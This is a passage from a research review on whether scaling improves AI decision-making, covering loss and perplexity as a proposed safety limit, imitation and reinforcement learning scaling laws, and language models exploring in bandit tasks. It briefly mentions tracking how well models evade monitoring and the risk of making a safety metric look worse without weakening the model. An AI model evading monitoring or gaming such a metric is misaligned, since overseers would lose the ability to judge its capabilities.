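
Small changes in how models are tested can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two separate projects had used, and showed three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores clearly improved with scale in one project but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, one project's models had losses too similar to show a trend, while the other project covered a wider range of losses and found one. So the lack of a trend across a narrow range of model sizes is weak support for the sceptic.

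The study uses data from only two projects, and the models from one of them had at most a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might make the trends more reliable. Most of the tests involve answering questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about decisions.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki made the relation between loss and ability a question of safety policy by proposing that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman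 and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

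First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives figures from a general capability score. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

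The same figures contain some evidence that scale helps. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also have roughly equal losses, and attributes much of the 22-point difference between their scores to reinforcement learning. This implies that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, and it scores ten points higher. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 was larger, but OpenAI may have changed more than the size, so scale may not account for all ten points.

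Ivanov's second objection is that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In his extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable in every other way.

The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that he wants companies to also track what fully trained models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

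Comparing losses between companies is hard even if nobody cheats. Mowshowitz points out that different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give different scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 300 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 250, the first model's loss per token is 1.0 and the second's is 1.2. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its published graph may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI used little held-out data, so he doesn't rule it out.

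Ivanov avoided several of these problems in a study of 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and measured perplexity on text that appeared after every model's training data ended. Web pages, code and other text gave similar results. He then fitted a formula that uses a model's release date and its base model's perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

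Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

This result counts against treating loss as a complete measure of ability, but it leaves a large role for better base models. It doesn't show how much of that role is due to size and data, because better training methods also lower perplexity. A benchmark index mostly rewards correct answers, so a high score doesn't guarantee a high return in a task with many choices.

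According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI's forecast gives the loss but not the abilities, so it doesn't yet meet Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's demand that defenders name both in advance.

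## Games and control tasks where size and data are varied

Simulated games and robots come closest to a fair test of the three readings, because researchers can measure return directly and hold most other factors constant. But the networks are far smaller than a frontier language model, and the environments are far simpler.

### Copying an expert at Atari and NetHack

A clone earns no reward during training and does no search, so its performance shows the effects of size and data without either. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained clones to play eight Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each playthrough. For each Atari game, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion samples of its play. The clones had between 1,000 and 5 million parameters. In NetHack,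 the expert was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules, and the clones had between 200,000 and 200 million parameters.

A larger network uses more computation on each example, so on a fixed budget it learns from fewer examples. At every budget, return rose with network size up to a best size and then fell. The return at the best size grew with the budget C according to

R = 1 / (a × C^γ + b)

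where a, b and γ are fitted constants and γ is negative. As C grows, the first term shrinks and the return approaches 1/b. In NetHack the best size grew as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49, so ten times the computation called for about three times as many parameters and three times as many examples.

Scale improved these clones' decisions, which refutes the claim that it never does. The Atari results also closely match the view that scale improves decisions up to the level shown in the data. In seven of the eight games, the clones reached their expert's return, and Tuyls and colleagues don't expect more computation to raise their returns further.

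NetHack is a less clear case. The best clone scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recorded games, but AutoAscend averaged 17,274 in the recordings. Tuyls and colleagues expect the curve to flatten well below that. Missing information may be part of the reason, because AutoAscend relies on its inventory and on what happened earlier in the game. The clones predicted its moves better when they could see the inventory and up to 4,096 steps of history. An agent that combined cloning with reinforcement learning scored 10,588, so training on outcomes can improve play beyond what imitation alone had yet achieved.

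Each game had only one expert, so the clones, unlike the chess models of Zhang and colleagues, couldn't gain from a vote among different players. All the games gave fairly frequent rewards. In a game with a single reward at the end, return might not rise smoothly even if the clone kept improving.

### Loss as a substitute for return

In all of these games, clones with a lower loss tended to get a higher return. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the results in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game they checked. Lambert and colleagues found no such clear link in their control tasks. One difference is that a clone has no planner that could exploit its mistakes. Pearce and colleagues also note that earlier reports of a weak link came from networks trained repeatedly on a small dataset, whereas these clones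 rarely or never trained on the same example twice.

Despite the correlation, some ways of reducing the loss may help less than others. With 40 billion NetHack examples, the fitted formulas gave an optimal size of 138 million parameters for the lowest loss but only 32 million for the highest return. The difference may not be real, because a second fitting method gave nearly the same growth rate for both optimal sizes. If it is real, choosing a model by its loss would make it about four times larger than is best for playing the game.

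Pearce and colleagues relied on loss in their own experiments because running agents in a modern video game is slow and expensive. They used 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four online game. They trained some transformers to clone the players' actions and others, called world models, to predict the next image from earlier images and actions. Loss followed power laws much like those for language, but the best way to divide computation between model size and data depended on how the network received the images. The best size for a world model grew as C^0.49, where C is training computation, when each image became 256 tokens, and as C^0.62 with 540 tokens. For clones, the exponent was 0.66 with one embedding per image and 0.32 with 540 tokens.

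These exponents describe how to divide a budget between size and data, but not how well the resulting agent plays. Pearce and colleagues argue that predicting a player's next action well requires understanding the player's objectives and skill, much as Andreas argues for text. They may be right, but their experiments didn't measure returns, so the results can't show which of the three readings is correct.

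### A chess network without search

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by searching through possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days to compute.

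The transformer receives a position and one legal move and predicts which of 128 ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. It repeats this for every legal move, and a simple rule then picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. The courier firm's rule likewise compares the predicted trips and picks the shorter one.

Ruoss and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the full dataset, entered them in a tournament with other programs, and reported the results as Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

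| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
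| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer would score about 83% against the smallest. Most of the improvement came between 9 and 136 million parameters. Doubling the size again added only 40 rating points, equivalent to a score of about 56% against the 136-million-parameter model. On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

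Memorization can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. More data also helped at every network size. In smaller experiments with only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted, learning the peculiarities of those games at the expense of new positions. They did not overfit with 100,000 games, so a bigger network was an advantage only when it had enough training data.

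Stockfish produced the training labels by searching in advance, and the networks learned to reproduce them. This is a good reason to doubt that scale created the chess knowledge, but a weaker reason to doubt that scale improved the play. All three networks learned from the same labels and used the same rule for choosing moves, and the larger ones still chose better in positions that none of them had seen.

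Ruoss and colleagues think training on an engine's labels is unlikely to produce a player much better than that engine. Their result supports the view that scale improves decisions up to the level shown in the data, but their largest network remained 412 points below the engine, and they don't know whether more scale would close the gap.

The chess result also fits the view that scale helps only when combined with something else, if the rule for picking the best predicted move counts as an addition. With a 9-million-parameter network, Ruoss and colleagues found that cloning Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while predicting the value of every move and picking the best solved 83.3%. But each position provides about 30 move values and only one best move, and most of the difference seems to come from this extra data. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison at several sizes,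 so it doesn't show whether the rule made size more useful. The Atari clones improved with size without such a rule.

There is also a small exception to the claim that the network plays without search. The network is given only the current position, not the moves that led to it, so in an easily won game it may switch between winning plans and never finish. When it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. They also added a check for moves that would cause a draw by repetition. These additions help the network finish games it has nearly won, but they don't explain how it reached winning positions.

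### Intrinsic performance

A reinforcement learning agent's return often rises unevenly. StarPilot, a simple shooting game, gives one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Its return can therefore jump suddenly when its skill improves only slightly.

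Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by measuring how much computation a return is worth. They call the result intrinsic performance. Suppose a researcher trains a small and a large network and records these hypothetical returns:

| Computation used | Small network | Large network | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 | 2 | 5 |
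| 2 units | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 units | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 8 units | 13 | 20 | 20 |

After 4 units of computation, the large network has a return of 10. The small network reaches that return after 2 units, the least computation any network needs, so the large network's intrinsic performance is 2. After 8 units, the large network's return has doubled to 20, which no network reached with less computation, so its intrinsic performance has quadrupled to 8.

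The best agents' intrinsic performance equals the computation spent on them by definition, so a straight line between the two proves nothing. The discovery was how intrinsic performance, I, depends on the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the game E:

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

N_c, E_c and the exponents are constants for each game, and the two α exponents determine β. The formula has nearly the same form as one Kaplan and colleagues used for language models. The first term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the second is the penalty for too little experience.

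Hilton and colleagues found that this formula fitted three games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task that rewards an agent for naming handwritten digits. In most of the Procgen experiments, the largest network had 512 times as many parameters as the smallest. The best network size grew as a power of the compute budget, with an exponent between about 0.40 and 0.65 in Procgen and about 0.76 in Dota 2. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50.

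An exponent of 0.50 also implies that, with unlimited experience, intrinsic performance grows as the square of the number of parameters. A network ten times larger would then reach a return that normally takes a hundred times the computation. How much higher that return is depends on the game. In CoinRun, which the agent either wins or loses, ten times the computation, divided well between size and experience, cut the ratio of losses to wins to about 40% of its previous value in the easy version and 33% in the hard one.

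Making the network larger could replace only some of the training experience. According to the fitted formula, an infinitely wide network playing the hard version of StarPilot would match the largest real network's final return after about half as many interactions. It would still need 18 million interactions to play as well as a person does after a few games, roughly 10,000 times as many as the person needs. Hilton and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because people already know how to recognise objects on a screen.

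The exact exponents are uncertain because the researchers couldn't tune the training separately for every budget and results varied between runs. The formula also can't forecast returns that no agent has reached yet. Larger networks made better decisions in these experiments, but every agent learned from rewards, so the experiments don't show whether size would help without them.

### Forecasts and a reversal in Craftax

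In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used Elo ratings so that they could predict the performance of agents not yet trained. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 versions of a game and treated each version as a match, won by the agent with the higher return. With every tenfold increase in computation, the best rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration. At those rates, an agent with ten times the computation would win about four matches out of five.

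They fitted these lines to small runs and tested them on runs with 10 and 100 times as much computation. At 100 times, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of 11 percentage points in the expected share of wins. A line fitted to the average return in Craftax failed badly at 10 times the computation. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with the previous record of 20.6%, but it also learned from 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier agent learned from 4 billion.

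Elo ignores the size of a victory. An agent that scores 21 points to its opponent's 20 in every match has as many wins as one that scores 200. A steady rise in rating therefore shows that larger runs produce better decisions more often, but not how much those decisions improve the score.

In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at budgets of 10^14 and 10^15 operations but lost to it at 3 × 10^14. Zheng and colleagues think the cause is the way the game rewards different skills. Agents first learn to fight enemies, then discover that entering the dungeon brings more reward. They don't need to fight to get in on the first level, so they stop fighting and forget how. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require extra capacity, and the smaller network gets more practice from the same amount of computation.

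At a fixed budget, a larger network trains on less experience, so this case doesn't show that extra size harms decisions when experience is held constant. It does depart from the smooth pattern seen in language models, where the training text stays the same as the model improves. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers every reinforcement learning task.

### AlphaZero with larger networks

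AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores the continuations. The network then learns from the moves the search selects and the results of games against itself. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, varied the network's size in Connect Four and Pentago, two board games in which players try to form a line. Hidden layers had between 4 and 256 units, and every agent could search up to 300 steps per move. The researchers trained each version six times.

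Playing strength rose in proportion to N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago when the agents trained for long enough. If two agents have N₁ and N₂ parameters, the first one's expected score in Connect Four is

1 / (1 + (N₂ / N₁)^0.88)

An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent would score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%. The trend stopped only when the agents came close to perfect play, which no network could improve on. When network size was optimal for the compute budget C, playing strength grew as C^0.55 in both games.

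A larger network needs more computation for each step of search, so giving every agent 300 steps favours the larger ones. Neumann and Gros therefore also compared Connect Four agents with equal computation per move, which let some small networks search a hundred times as many steps as the largest. Larger networks still played better, but this trend held only up to a certain size, which was smaller when the agents had less computation.

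The results don't hold for every game. In Oware, a game played with seeds and pits, performance improved with network size up to medium-sized networks, but the largest networks did worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros suspect a training problem, partly because a modified training method fixed similar failures in a toy game. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so its best possible play is at least as good, but training may not reach it.

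The AlphaZero results show that larger networks make better decisions when the system already has search and rewards. They don't show that search and rewards are necessary, because that would require the same networks to play without them. The nearest test compared the networks' own move suggestions with the choices of a perfect Connect Four player. Larger networks came closer to the perfect choices but were still far from them, and the smallest networks did worse than they would have by giving every legal move the same probability. With search, however, the large agents played almost perfectly.

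This gives some support to the view that scale works in combination, but the test was harsh. It used positions from random games, which strong players seldom reach, and it counted a move as wrong if it won more slowly than necessary, so an agent could win every game and still fail. For the same reason, loss was a poor guide to playing strength here, though it was a good one for the Atari clones.

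### Very deep networks that reach new goals

Most reinforcement learning researchers use networks with only two to five layers for simulated robots, partly because larger ones have rarely helped much. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, got much larger gains by combining deeper networks with self-supervised learning. Their agents receive a goal, such as a place to reach, but no demonstrations or rewards. A critic network learns to tell whether a state came later in the same attempt as a given action or in a different attempt. The policy learns to choose the actions that the critic scores as most likely to lead to the goal.

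The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot crosses a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid robot reaches a target | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid robot gets around a wall | 3.2 | 159 |

Scores often jumped at a particular depth, and the robots' behaviour changed too. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, while with 16 it walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in its way. Performance was still improving when the critic reached 1,024 layers.

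Deeper networks also represented the maze differently. In one task, the four-legged robot first had to move away from its goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic's estimates seemed to depend on straight-line distance to the goal, while the 64-layer critic's followed the path around the wall. The researchers also trained agents only on journeys of up to 3 units and tested them on longer ones. The 4-layer agent completed only the easiest, with a goal 4 units away, while the 64-layer agent sometimes completed the hardest, which covered about 6. The deeper networks could combine short journeys into a longer one, which goes beyond smoothing the representation of the same data.

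A better agent also explores more and so collects better data. Wang and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of size by having one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Extra capacity therefore improved decisions directly, but only with data that covered enough of the task.

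Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. In three tasks, an 8-layer network did better than 4-layer networks that were up to eight times as wide and had many more parameters. When the chess transformers had the same total number of parameters, those with 2 layers solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles and those with 16 solved 81.3%, but 32 layers brought no further gain. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the shape of a language model hardly affected its loss.

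The gains also depended on the learning method. Standard methods for the same tasks showed no benefit beyond 4 layers. When Wang and colleagues applied their own method to recorded data, so that the agent could no longer explore, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. These results show that scale can improve decisions, and they support the claim that it does so only under the right conditions. In this case, the conditions were a suitable learning method and a supply of fresh experience, with no demonstrator whose skill could limit the agent's.

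### A thousand times more data without better decisions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded experience without letting it act. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enough data would let it solve long tasks. Simulated robots had to rearrange several cubes, solve two button puzzles and cross a giant maze. The researchers recorded scripted programs making the robots move around, press buttons or place cubes at random, and increased the amount of data from 1 million to 1 billion steps.

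Park and colleagues made the tasks easier in other respects. The networks received exact positions instead of camera images, and the recordings covered the kinds of goals being tested. Still, none of the four standard methods, including behaviour cloning, solved all the tasks. All four failed completely with the cubes, and on other tasks their success rates often stopped improving far below 100%. For one of the better methods, they also tried networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. The larger networks did somewhat better on some tasks but still didn't master them, and sometimes they did worse.

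The researchers blame the tasks' long horizon. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate an action's value by adding the reward for one step to the network's estimate of the next situation's value. Any error in that later estimate carries over into the earlier one, and so on back to the start of the task.

They tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. At each position, the agent chooses between two actions, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. On a lock with 4,096 positions, the value of success has to pass through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start. If the method instead adds up the rewards for 64 steps before using an estimate, the value passes through only about 64 estimates. If every estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

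The 64-step method did much better than the one-step method on long locks, and larger networks gave the one-step method little or no help. The one-step method's predictions were much further from the true values because its training targets contained its own earlier mistakes. Training error alone did not reveal this, since both methods had similar errors on their training targets.

Shortening the horizon also helped the robots. Adding up several steps of reward improved results on many tasks with networks of the same size. On other tasks, it helped to split the policy in two, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the movements to reach it. For the cubes, cloning without this split achieved nothing, regardless of the amount of data. Only SHARSA, a method that shortens the horizon in both ways, made real progress on all four tasks.

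On the hardest tasks, a thousand times more data helped little until the researchers changed how the agents learned or chose actions. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the view that scale improves decisions only in combination with something else. It doesn't establish that view for every task, since the standard methods did well on shorter versions with fewer objects. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that a much larger, carefully tuned network might have succeeded, but testing this would have taken more resources than they had.

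Even SHARSA didn't reach 100% on all four tasks with a billion steps, and more data sometimes made its results worse. Shortening the horizon can also remove information that the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of a fixed length can make good and bad policies look identical, even with unlimited data. If a courier firm judged each turn only by the next ten junctions, it could never learn that a turn leads to a traffic jam at the twentieth.

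## How language models of different sizes choose under uncertainty

The networks in those games and simulations learned a single task from scratch. A language model starts a new decision with whatever it learned from predicting text, and researchers can describe the decision in a prompt. The simplest problem they use is the multi-armed bandit. The player has several options, called arms, and each pays out at random around its own fixed average, which the player doesn't know. The player pulls one arm per step and tries to collect as much as possible in a limited number of steps.

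The option that looks best so far may not be the best one. Suppose a courier has 50 mornings left in a job. The bridge takes 30 minutes. A new tunnel will take either 25 minutes or 40, with equal probability, and one trip will show which. The tunnel's expected time is 32.5 minutes, so a courier who thinks only about today takes the bridge. Trying the tunnel on the first morning adds 2.5 minutes on average, but it has an even chance of saving 5 minutes on each of the other 49 mornings, an average saving of 122.5 minutes. On the last morning, the same trip would still add 2.5 minutes on average, with no later mornings on which to save time. Choosing an option in order to learn about it is called exploring. A greedy player only exploits, which means always choosing the best option found so far.

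When payouts are noisy, one pull rarely settles the matter. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by giving each arm a score and pulling the arm with the highest one. In a common version, for payouts between 0 and 1, the score is

average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of steps so far and n is how often the player has pulled that arm. After 20 steps, an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 16 pulls scores 1.21, and an arm that has averaged 0.4 over 4 pulls scores 1.62, so UCB pulls the second. An arm with no pulls has an unlimited bonus, so UCB begins by trying every arm once.

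Bandit tasks isolate the quality of a model's choices because they require little else. The situation never changes, the whole history fits in a prompt, and the arms can have meaningless names, so more factual knowledge about the arms can't help a larger model. It may well have learned a description of UCB in training, however.

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) found that language models mostly failed to explore in multi-armed bandit games. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and the prompt summarized each arm's results instead of listing every pull. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which follows the same set-up, tracks a particularly bad outcome, in which a player never picks the best arm in the second half of the game.

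### Copying and exploring at three sizes

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described each model as a bandit algorithm in a room of coloured buttons and listed its earlier choices and rewards. Each model played 64 games of 50 steps.

They also tested whether the models simply copied the choices they saw. They wrote histories of random choices among ten arms, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and recorded how often the model picked the most frequent arm regardless of its reward.

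| | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most frequent arm | 96% | not given | 14% |
| Share of 10 arms tried, with written reasoning | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Share of 10 arms tried, without it | about 25% | about 25% | about 25% |

The fall in copying is a real improvement in decision-making. A player choosing at random would pick the most frequent of ten arms 10% of the time, so the largest model copied only slightly more often than chance. Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying is left over from pretraining. After a long run of "green", the next word in a text probably is "green", so the small model may have been making a reasonable prediction about text even though it was choosing a poor arm.

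Exploration also improved with size, but it remained limited. The models tried few new arms after the first ten steps because they settled on the best arm they had found. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45% of them. Without written reasoning, size made no difference to the share of arms tried, which fits the view that scale improves decisions only in combination with something else, in this case inference compute.

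The plateau between 9 and 27 billion parameters is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models to match a larger model's predictions, and they may have inherited some of its behaviour. Trying fewer arms can also be reasonable. With 20 arms and 50 steps, trying each arm once takes 40% of the steps, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had less regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the short game. It also means that the share of arms tried is a poor substitute for measuring regret when there are few steps.

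### What rewards and demonstrations changed

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts they won. Regret fell at both sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model at first tried fewer arms than before, but by the end of training the share of arms it tried had risen by 12 percentage points. When its history contained at most ten repeats, the rate at which it copied the most frequent arm fell from 70% to 35%, although it still copied heavily after long runs of repeats. Adding a point of reward each time the model tried a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

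The small model also learned to play noughts and crosses by the same method. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 is a loss. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average.

Forcing every model to try each arm once before choosing freely worked even better than the reward for untried arms. With this help, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB. It could evidently use information about the arms once it had some, so its main weakness was collecting that information.

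Behaviour cloning gave perhaps the most informative result about scale. The researchers recorded 32,000 games played by UCB and trained the 2-billion-parameter model to predict UCB's choices. The model's regret was then about the same as UCB's. This small model was therefore large enough to play the game well, but it had lacked data that showed exploration. Ordinary text may contain little exploration, since people tend to write about the option they chose and leave out the ones they tried first. The result supports the view that models improve up to the level shown in their data, and it means that adding parameters was an inefficient way to fix this weakness.

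More reasoning could also make up for some of the difference in size. When the researchers doubled the limit on written reasoning during training from 256 to 512 tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model performed as well as the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest open model in Ivanov's study of perplexity has a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 2. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger models but didn't test any.

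### Bandits with newer models

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) also compares models of different sizes. The models played a ten-turn game with three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25 points. The arms had either random strings as names or misleading names, with "Highest Reward" attached to the worst arm. Regret runs from 0 for always choosing the best arm to 1 for always choosing the worst. A player who tries each of the two worse arms once loses 25 + 50 points out of a possible loss of 500, which is a regret of 0.15.

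| Player | Arms tried, random names | Regret, random names | Regret, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 3.0 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.0 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The larger Qwen3 models did explore when the names were random, and their regret came close to the lowest possible for a player who tries every arm. This counts against any general claim that size doesn't help exploration. But a three-armed bandit with no noise is about as easy as a bandit problem can be, and the improvement stopped at 14 billion parameters because there was almost nothing left to gain.

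OLMo 3.1 is as large as the biggest Qwen3 model but explored less, so something other than size affects exploration. OLMo was able to explore, since it tried all three arms when Austin and colleagues added a warning about misleading names and the sentence "Make sure to explore" to the prompt. It also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, although this doesn't change which arm is best.

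Misleading names hurt the models at every size, and the harm shows no steady trend with size. Some of this regret comes from trusting the prompt, which is usually sensible, but one decision by Gemini is harder to excuse. Gemini was recommending clothes to a user in a cold climate, and the researchers had secretly made the tank top the best choice. After seeing a T-shirt score 50 and a flannel shirt score 25, Gemini went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suits cold weather, and it rejected the tank top without ever trying it. Better knowledge of clothing made this decision worse. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences between the scores mean little.

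### Gathering evidence and using it

A player can score poorly in a bandit task by collecting the wrong evidence or by misusing good evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. Some buttons may be temporarily unavailable, and only the final answer counts. If the first press is button A and it shows red, the probability that A favours red rises from 25% to 37.5%. The best plan in this game is always to press the available button most likely to favour red, which leads to the right answer 67.8% of the time. People were right about 61% of the time, similar to the best language models.

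To find out where a player lost points, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have answered correctly from the evidence the player had gathered. Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the loss from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from gathering poor evidence by only 3.0. Every model gathered worse evidence than people did. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that thinking brought models up to human levels of deliberate exploration when the payouts stayed the same, but not when they changed over time.

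Guiomar and colleagues also checked how well size predicted success across 19 open models. Size alone accounted for 8.8% of the variation, while the type of training accounted for 86.2%. These figures don't fully separate scale from other factors. The researchers grouped the models into base models, models that reason briefly and models trained to reason at length, and they allowed the base models only one token per answer. The 86.2% therefore includes the effect of inference compute. The models also came from many families, so differences between developers could hide an effect of size within each family.

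Frontier models still explore poorly in at least one harder setting. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that can make 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. At each step, the model either measured a new candidate or re-tested an old one. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the list of past choices and readings in each prompt. In the main test, the search began at a candidate worth 6.87, and the best was worth 8.76. A simple script that makes small changes to its best candidate reached 7.87 on average. Five language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached between 7.62 and 7.76.

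Opus 4.7 and two other models re-tested candidates too much, using 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests, compared with 24% for the script. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. It used only 14% of its measurements on re-tests and often chose its winner based on one lucky reading. On a set of real protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in a whole campaign. Providing a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models that did too much of it, much as forcing Gemma 2 to try every arm had improved its play.

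Karim and Keon adjusted the script's settings after seeing the results, which gave the script an advantage, and GPT-6.1 Sol did at least as well as the script on one of the real datasets. They didn't compare model sizes, but their experiment shows that these models' scale and later training, whatever they were, were not enough to make them explore well without help.

### The knowing-doing gap

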